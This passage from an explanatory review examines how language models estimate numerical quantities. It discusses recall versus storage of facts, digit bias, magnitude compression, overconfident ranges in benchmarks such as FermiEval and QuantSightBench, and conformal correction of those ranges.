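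GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, far more than they could recall on demand. The table compares facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Rarity affected recall much more than storage.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

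In models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

This matters for quantities that text states only a few times, because a model may have stored such a value and still fail to give it when asked. Models would then be less accurate on rarely stated quantities, as the hypothesis predicts, but letting them reason could remove much of the difference without changing the training text.

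A quantity that text never states is different, because the model has no passage to complete and no fact to store. The researchers also chose facts that a model couldn't guess, but a model can often infer roughly how much a kettle weighs. They don't report separate results for numbers. Two of the four questions also gave the answer and asked for the subject, which wouldn't work for a weight because thousands of things weigh 2.7 kg.

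The method would work well for shop pages. Researchers could give a model the description of a particular kettle, cut off just before its weight, and have the model complete it. They could then ask for the weight in an ordinary question. A model that completed the page correctly but got the question wrong would have a recall problem.

### Do common digits attract estimates?

A model that is unsure of a number still has to write some digit, and it may favour the common ones. *Benford's Curse* takes its name from Benford's law, a pattern found in many collections of real figures. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is:

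share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. *Benford's Curse* reports that the digits in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus follow this pattern closely.

The researchers gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often, so an unbiased model would write each digit 10% of the time. In four of the tasks, the digit 1 made up 12% to 22% of the digits in Mistral 7B's answers. The preference for small digits was even stronger at the point where an answer first went wrong.

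They traced the preference to individual neurons, mostly in the later layers, and switched off the 0.01% that most strongly favoured 1, but only while the model was writing digits. Mistral's share of 1s fell to 11–12%. Accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +1.3 points across four models and four tasks. Switching off the neurons corrected up to 5% of the answers on a task, so the preference for 1 does cause some errors, but it also introduced about as many new ones.

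One of the corrected errors was large. A model solving an equation whose last step was 5,856 ÷ 366 had written 161 instead of 16, a log error of 1.

A preference for 1 is a fault in this test only because the researchers made all digits equally common. Real quantities often start with 1. If the weights of household objects follow Benford's law, a model with no other clue to the first digit should choose 1 more often than 9. Getting only the first digit wrong also changes an estimate by less than a factor of ten. Writing 1 instead of 3, for example, gives a log error of −0.48. The preference therefore can't explain estimates that are wrong by a factor of a hundred, which must have the wrong number of digits or the wrong power of ten.

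### Falling back on common words

The same thing may happen with tokens of every kind. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied what models predict when the preceding text gives them little to go on. They found that a model's output layer contains a single direction that encodes how common each token is in ordinary text. This let them split each prediction into two parts:

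probability of a token ∝ (frequency of the token)^λ × (support from the context)

The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on frequency, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Liu and colleagues found that λ was lower after "In the Louvre, we can find the" than after "In this world, we can find the", because the Louvre narrows down what might come next. λ also fell as a model got further into an article, but stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words. Larger models generally relied less on frequency.

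The effect could be substantial for numerals. If the context fits "1" and "9" equally well as the first digit of an answer, but "1" is six times as common in the corpus, a model with a λ of 0.5 would be about 2.4 (√6) times as likely to write "1" as "9".

λ depends on everything the context reveals about the next token, so it may not be higher when a model writes the weight of a kettle than when it writes the population of France. A question about weight in kilograms makes it almost certain that a number comes next, so λ might be low even if the model is guessing which number. Liu and colleagues measured λ across all the tokens of Wikipedia articles, most of which are not numerals. Measuring it only at the first digit of an estimate would be easy in an open model, since the calculation needs only the model's output and a count of how common each token is.

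### Small quantities too high, large ones too low

Magnitude compression causes much larger errors than a preference for 1. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured it by fitting a straight line to each model's errors on the realFP problems, leaving out extremely large and small answers:

log error = slope × (log₁₀ of the true value − crossing point)

All 15 slopes were negative, from −0.21 to −0.48. The crossing point is where the line predicts no error in either direction, and its median was 6.3, which is the logarithm of about two million. With a slope of −0.3, a true value of 100 gives:

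log error = −0.3 × (2 − 6.3) = 1.29

The estimate would be about 20 times too high. The same line predicts large underestimates at the other end.

| True value | Predicted log error | Predicted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.29 | about 1,950 |
| 2 million | 0 | 2 million |
| 10 billion | −1.11 | about 780 million |

The line describes an average over hundreds of very different questions and shouldn't be applied to a single object. For a kettle that weighs 2.7 kg, it predicts an estimate of about 156 kg. If the question asks for grams, the true value becomes 2,700 and the predicted estimate falls to about 20 kg. The prediction changes with the unit even though the kettle's weight doesn't, so the line can't be describing the model's representation of that weight.

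Compression also accounts for only a small part (median 17%, range 6–29%) of the error that a model repeats each time it answers the same question. Most of the repeated error is specific to the question, as one would expect if models lack particular facts.

### Why caution would look the same

Compression could be a mapping error, in which the model represents the quantity correctly but shifts it towards the middle when writing the number. It could also be a sensible response to having very little information, as with the population estimates for Cook County.

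The size of the effect is also easy to reproduce. Let the logarithms of the true values in a test average 6.3, with a standard deviation of 3. Let the model have an unbiased clue to each one, with a typical error of 2. The estimate with the smallest average squared error gives the clue a weight of 3² ÷ (3² + 2²) = 0.69, and the average gets the rest:

log₁₀ of the estimate = 0.69 × clue + 0.31 × 6.3

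For a true value of 100, the clue is 2 on average, so the estimate is about 2,100, or 21 times the true value. The slope is −0.31, within the range that Fortuna and Bertalanič found, even though this imaginary model writes out its estimate exactly.

Stretching a model's answers away from the middle can help tell pure distortion from pure caution. If the model had correct beliefs and only compressed them in writing, stretching would fix its answers. With a slope of −0.3, this would mean multiplying their distances from the middle on the logarithmic scale by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. The best multiplier would be 1, meaning no stretching, if the model were exactly as cautious as it should be.

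Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted such a correction to nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest. The best multiplier was below 1, so the correction moved the estimates even closer to the middle. That wouldn't happen if the models had correct beliefs and only distorted them when reporting. The models seem to have been wrong about the quantities themselves and, if anything, not cautious enough. The correction removed their general tendency to guess too high, but left the errors on particular questions as large as before.

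Some distortion is still possible, since a model could form a wrong belief and then compress it. Wrong reference answers in realFP would also lower the multiplier.

If compression came from a fixed habit in writing numbers, the crossing point, where the models stop overestimating, should be about the same in every test. On the questions about marbles and other small objects in containers, the median crossing point was about 800 instead of two million, so the models may have been guessing towards a typical value for the kind of question. But the figure of 800 is very rough because it comes from only 15 questions, with answers between 13 and 382.

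If compression comes from caution, it should be strongest for the quantities models know least about, so implicit quantities should show steeper slopes than explicit ones of the same size. A fault in writing numbers would affect both equally. The Cook County estimates fit the caution explanation, since GPT-6.1 Sol compressed the differences between neighbourhoods but gave the county's total exactly. However, the county is also thousands of times larger than the neighbourhoods and far more famous.

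A cleaner test would be to ask a model for the weight of a full kettle in kilograms, grams and ounces, and then ask whether the kettle is heavier than a 2 kg dumbbell and whether it is heavier than a 4 kg one. If the model represents the weight as 2.7 kg and errs only in writing the number, it should get both comparisons right while giving three inconsistent figures. If it represents the wrong weight, its answers should all be wrong but consistent with one another.

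## Do stated ranges contain the true value as often as claimed?

A model that can't precisely estimate the weight of a full kettle could still give a useful answer by stating a wide enough range. But models usually make their ranges too narrow, even for quantities that text often states. It is much less clear whether their ranges miss the true value more often for quantities that text rarely states.

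### Ranges in powers of ten

Epstein and colleagues built their test, FermiEval, from Fermi problems used in the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One problem is to estimate how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. The answer key gives only the power of ten, which is 11 for this problem. Models reply with a lowest and a highest power, so "10 and 12" means between 10 billion and a trillion pounds. In the main tests, the researchers asked three small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok) for ranges at four confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%.

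On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time, and asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed that rate. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. If a model's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, its 99% range should be about 1.6 times as wide as its 90% range, so a 90% range spanning four powers of ten should widen to about six.

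Many of the misses were also large. Epstein and colleagues score each range with a formula in which lower is better:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the range to the answer

Here α is the share of ranges allowed to miss, which is 0.01 at 99% confidence, so each power of ten between the true value and the range adds 200 points. GPT-4o-mini's average score of 238 implies that when its 99% ranges missed, they were off by about three powers of ten on average. A few very large misses could account for much of that average.

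Errors in the answer key probably explain some of the misses. The key says it takes 10¹³ pennies to cover Pennsylvania. That many pennies would cover about 2,900 square kilometres, but the state's area is about 119,000, so it would take about 4 × 10¹⁴. The paper prints only four examples, and this is one of them. Still, if the models were calibrated, about a third of the key would have to be wrong to bring coverage down to 65%.

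### Newer models

Larger and newer models do better, though on a different task. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about figures that had not yet appeared in the news, such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. The models could search older news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true value most often (79.1% of the time), followed by those of Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%). DeepSeek v3.2's ranges contained it least often (61.5%).

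Qin and Andriushchenko tested three models at several confidence levels. Unlike the models in FermiEval, these widened their ranges when asked for more confidence, but not enough. When the prompt didn't state a confidence level, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the true value fell to 68%.

Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors, but progress may not be steady. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate of the 15 models was not the best calibrated.

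### Do models use only a slice of what they know?

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a full distribution of possible answers but perceives only a slice of it each time it replies. They call this a perception tunnel. Suppose the slice holds 65% of the probability. In one reply it might run from the 10th to the 75th percentile, and in another from the 30th to the 95th. The model treats the slice as the whole distribution, so its 90% range covers only 90% of the slice. If the full distribution is correct, then:

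coverage = size of slice × confidence requested

For a slice of 65%, this predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% when the prompt asks for 90%, 95% and 99%. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was close, at 63%, 59% and 64%. However, these results are equally consistent with a model that gives roughly the same range at every confidence level.

Asking the same question many times would be a better test. With a 65% slice, the lower end of a 90% range should vary between about the 3rd and the 38th percentile of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that the 5th percentile of these lower ends is also the 5th percentile of the full distribution, and that the same holds for the upper ends at the 95th percentile. Combining many narrow ranges should therefore produce a correct 90% range, whatever the size of the slice. The paper doesn't report trying this. If the ends barely moved between replies,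 the hypothesis would be wrong. If they moved but the combined range still missed too often, the model's full distribution would be wrong as well.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a model's repeated answers to a question share about 90% of their error. This seems roughly compatible with a slice that moves around, because the middle of a 65% slice moves only between the 33rd and 67th percentiles. If the logarithms of the possible values follow a normal distribution, this movement would produce about 6% of the variance in error, not far from the 9% that they found to be random.

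Forecasts of yes-or-no events fit the slice explanation less well. If a model's full distribution gives a cancer trial a 75% chance of completion, using only a 65% slice of it would make the model's forecasts vary between 62% and 100%, depending on the slice. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) found that repeated forecasts for the same trial typically differed by only about 2 percentage points. This evidence is indirect, because forecasts would also be stable if the models were nearly certain about most trials. However, DeepSeek's forecasts switched between 0% and 100% on 21% of the trials, as would be expected if it used a very thin slice.

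Epstein and colleagues also suggest that writing out one line of reasoning makes a model too sure of it. For example, a model that assumes a school has 500 pupils may give a range that ignores the possibility of 1,000. Two findings count against this being the main cause of overconfidence. Hobor and colleagues found that two models that don't reason first were about as overconfident as the rest, and in Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, more reasoning raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%.

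### Overconfidence when no number is missing

Models can be overconfident even when they aren't estimating an unknown quantity. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports models' confidence in each option of four-option multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged between 135% and 243% when the user proposed the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

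Overconfidence also appears with quantities published in official tables. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told 11 models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models also stated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. On average, the models gave a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 10%. They were underconfident about being within 20 years, at 81% compared with 92%.

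The five reasoning models were nearly calibrated overall about a published quantity, as the hypothesis predicts. Their confidence averaged 53.5%, compared with a true average of 54.2%, while the other six models averaged 66.5%, compared with 52.8%. But there was no comparable unpublished quantity, and judging a given range may be easier than choosing one. The kind of uncertainty also differs, because people die at different ages, whereas a particular full kettle has one weight that the model doesn't know.

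Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, put all the necessary numbers in the prompt. In one example, someone blindly takes a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to complete the sentence with the marble's colour. The chance of red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

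This experiment measures the probability of the next word, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o treats red as almost certain. A person asked to name the more likely colour should also say "red" every time, even if they know the chances are nearly equal. If someone asked GPT-4o for the chance of red, it might well answer 99/197. Lovering and colleagues assume that the word probabilities should match the chances in the story. That is a reasonable goal for some uses, but it is different from giving ranges that contain the true value as often as claimed.

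Some models chose the larger number, but GPT-4o-mini often picked whichever colour came first in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B picked the second. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) describes a repeat of the test on newer models. GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, always favoured the colour with more marbles, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the first colour.

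### Correcting ranges with known answers

Conformal correction widens a model's ranges by an amount calculated from questions with known answers. It doesn't require knowing why the ranges are too narrow.

Suppose we want 80% coverage and have nine questions whose answers are powers of ten. Each question's score is the distance from the model's range to the answer, and it is zero or negative if the answer lies inside the range. The table lists the questions from lowest score to highest.

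| Model's range | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 8 to 10 | 9 | −1 |
| −2 to 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 to 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 11 to 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 to 7 | 11 | 4 |

The ranges contain only five of the nine answers. The correction is one of the nine scores, ranked from smallest to largest. Its rank is the desired coverage times one more than the number of questions, rounded up if necessary. For 80% coverage, the rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 2. The correction therefore extends every new range by two powers of ten at each end. If the model answers "3 to 4" (in powers of ten) to a tenth question, the corrected range is 1 to 6.

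If the tenth question is of the same kind as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The score therefore has at least an 80% chance of being 2 or lower, in which case the corrected range contains the answer. But the correction can make a range so wide that it is nearly useless. In this example, it turns "between 1,000 and 10,000" into "between 10 and a million".

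The correction also requires many questions at high confidence levels, at least 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With 500 questions, the correction for 99% is the fifth-largest score, so a few mistakes in the answer key could determine it. On FermiEval, the correction brought all three models' coverage close to the requested level.

Hobor and colleagues used a version that multiplies the width of each range instead of adding a fixed amount. To reach 95% coverage, the corrected ranges typically had to extend 2 to 5 times the original width on each side of the best estimate. The paper describes the corrected ranges as 2 to 5 times as wide, but its formula makes them 4 to 10 times as wide. With a multiplier of 3, for example, a range of 38–42% around an estimate of 40% becomes 28–52%.

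The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used for the correction, so a correction based on printed facts could fail on implicit quantities. Suppose a model's log errors on printed facts are normally distributed with a typical size of 0.1, and its ranges extend 0.1 either side of its estimate. Those ranges contain the true value 68% of the time, and widening them to 0.196 either side raises this coverage to 95%. The table shows the coverage of the corrected ranges if the typical log error on implicit quantities is 0.3.

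| Model's original ranges for implicit quantities | Correction adds a fixed amount | Correction multiplies the width |
|---|---|---|
| As wide as for printed facts | 49% | 49% |
| Three times as wide | 81% | 95% |

Multiplying works if the model's own ranges widen in proportion to its errors. If they don't, a user who trusts the corrected 95% ranges will be misled about half the time. Neither Epstein and colleagues nor Hobor and colleagues tested this, because they tested each correction on the same kind of questions they had used to calculate it.

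Including both kinds of quantity in the calibration questions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the guarantee applies only to average coverage. A correction could reach 95% overall with 99% coverage on printed facts and 91% on implicit quantities. It would be safer to calculate a separate correction for implicit quantities, using ones that someone has measured.

### Reading probabilities and retraining models

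Epstein and colleagues also built ranges without asking the model to state them. They had GPT-4o-mini answer with a single power of ten and recorded the probability of each possible first token. Starting with the most probable power, they added others until the total probability passed the chosen level. The range ran from the lowest of these powers to the highest.

Token probabilities can be very lopsided, as the marbles show, so the researchers adjusted them with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 2 turns odds of 99 to 1 into about 10 to 1. The researchers chose the temperature using the answers to their 500 training questions, although they describe the method as needing no calibration questions.

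| Confidence requested | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage of token ranges | Score of stated ranges | Score of token ranges | Score after conformal correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The token ranges had much better coverage than the stated ranges but scored worse at the 90% level, presumably because they were much wider. Conformal correction scored best at every level.

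Token probabilities are also less widely available. Epstein and colleagues could use them only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other two companies didn't provide enough of them, and Kensho notes that none are available for many newer reasoning models. The method also works best when a single token determines the size of the answer, as with powers of ten. But powers of ten are too coarse for estimating a kettle's weight, since knowing that it is between 1 and 10 kg isn't much help.

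Another approach is to train models to produce better probabilities. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 open models to generate random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. In one version, they trained the models to match the correct probability for each token. If the possible answers are 12, 15 and 20, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, a model that writes one digit at a time should start with "1" 60% of the time and follow that "1" with "2" or "5" equally often. In the other version, they trained the models on numbers drawn at random from the distribution.

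Both methods typically reduced the error on unfamiliar distributions to between a quarter and a half of its original size. Most of the models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. However, arithmetic scores fell substantially.

This training teaches a model to follow a distribution that someone else specifies. A prompt asking for a kettle's weight doesn't specify one, so the model would have to supply its own, which might be wrong. Baldelli and colleagues didn't test calibration about a model's own knowledge, which they distinguish from their goal. If the skill did transfer to such prompts, asking for the weight 100 times would show the full spread of the model's own distribution.

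### Are the ranges worse for implicit quantities?

Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*. They asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would identify causes and effects in 13 datasets. Nine are standard datasets that appear in many papers. The researchers generated the other four, so no text could state how the algorithms perform on them.

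The models' ranges contained the true result 17.7% of the time for the standard datasets and 11.7% for the new ones. Seven of the eight models had lower coverage on the new datasets, and the exception was Claude Opus 4.6, with 36% on the standard datasets and 47% on the new ones. On average, the ranges were more than twice as wide for the new datasets. The hypothesis predicts wider ranges with lower coverage if models detect that they have less information about unpublished results but don't widen their ranges enough.

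Dataset size could explain both differences, though. On the smallest new dataset, which has 12 variables, coverage was 20.3%, higher than the average for the standard datasets, and the ranges were narrower than average. On the largest, which has 60 variables, coverage was 6.2% and the ranges were seven times as wide as on the smallest. One of the four performance measures is a count of errors, which can be much higher with more variables. Two of the three prompts also didn't specify a confidence level, so it isn't clear what coverage a calibrated model should have had.

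Comparing different tests of Claude Opus 4.5 also doesn't show whether its ranges are less reliable for statistics that text rarely states. Its 95% ranges contained 43% of the true values in the test by Hobor and colleagues, which uses such statistics, and its 90% ranges contained 65–73% of the news figures in QuantSightBench. But the news questions came with background information, and the news figures weren't in the training text either, because the events hadn't happened yet. OpenEstimate can't answer the question because its results don't separate published statistics from unpublished ones.

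In QuantSightBench, coverage was about 86% when a model finished after one round of searching and 65% when it took five. Figures that are hard to find in text may also be harder to estimate, or models may search more when a question is difficult for other reasons. For most models, coverage was also above 80% for answers between 1 and 10 but below 65% for answers over 100,000. If a test's implicit quantities are small, such as measurements of a kettle, and its explicit ones are large, such as national populations, models could therefore look better calibrated on the implicit ones because of size alone.

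A fairer test could use two weights for the same object, such as a kettle's empty weight, which shops often print, and its full weight, which is only about three times as large. Researchers could weigh several hundred containers, empty and full, and ask a model for a 90% range for each weight. If the ranges contained the true value for 75% of the empty weights and 55% of the full ones, for example, that would support the hypothesis.
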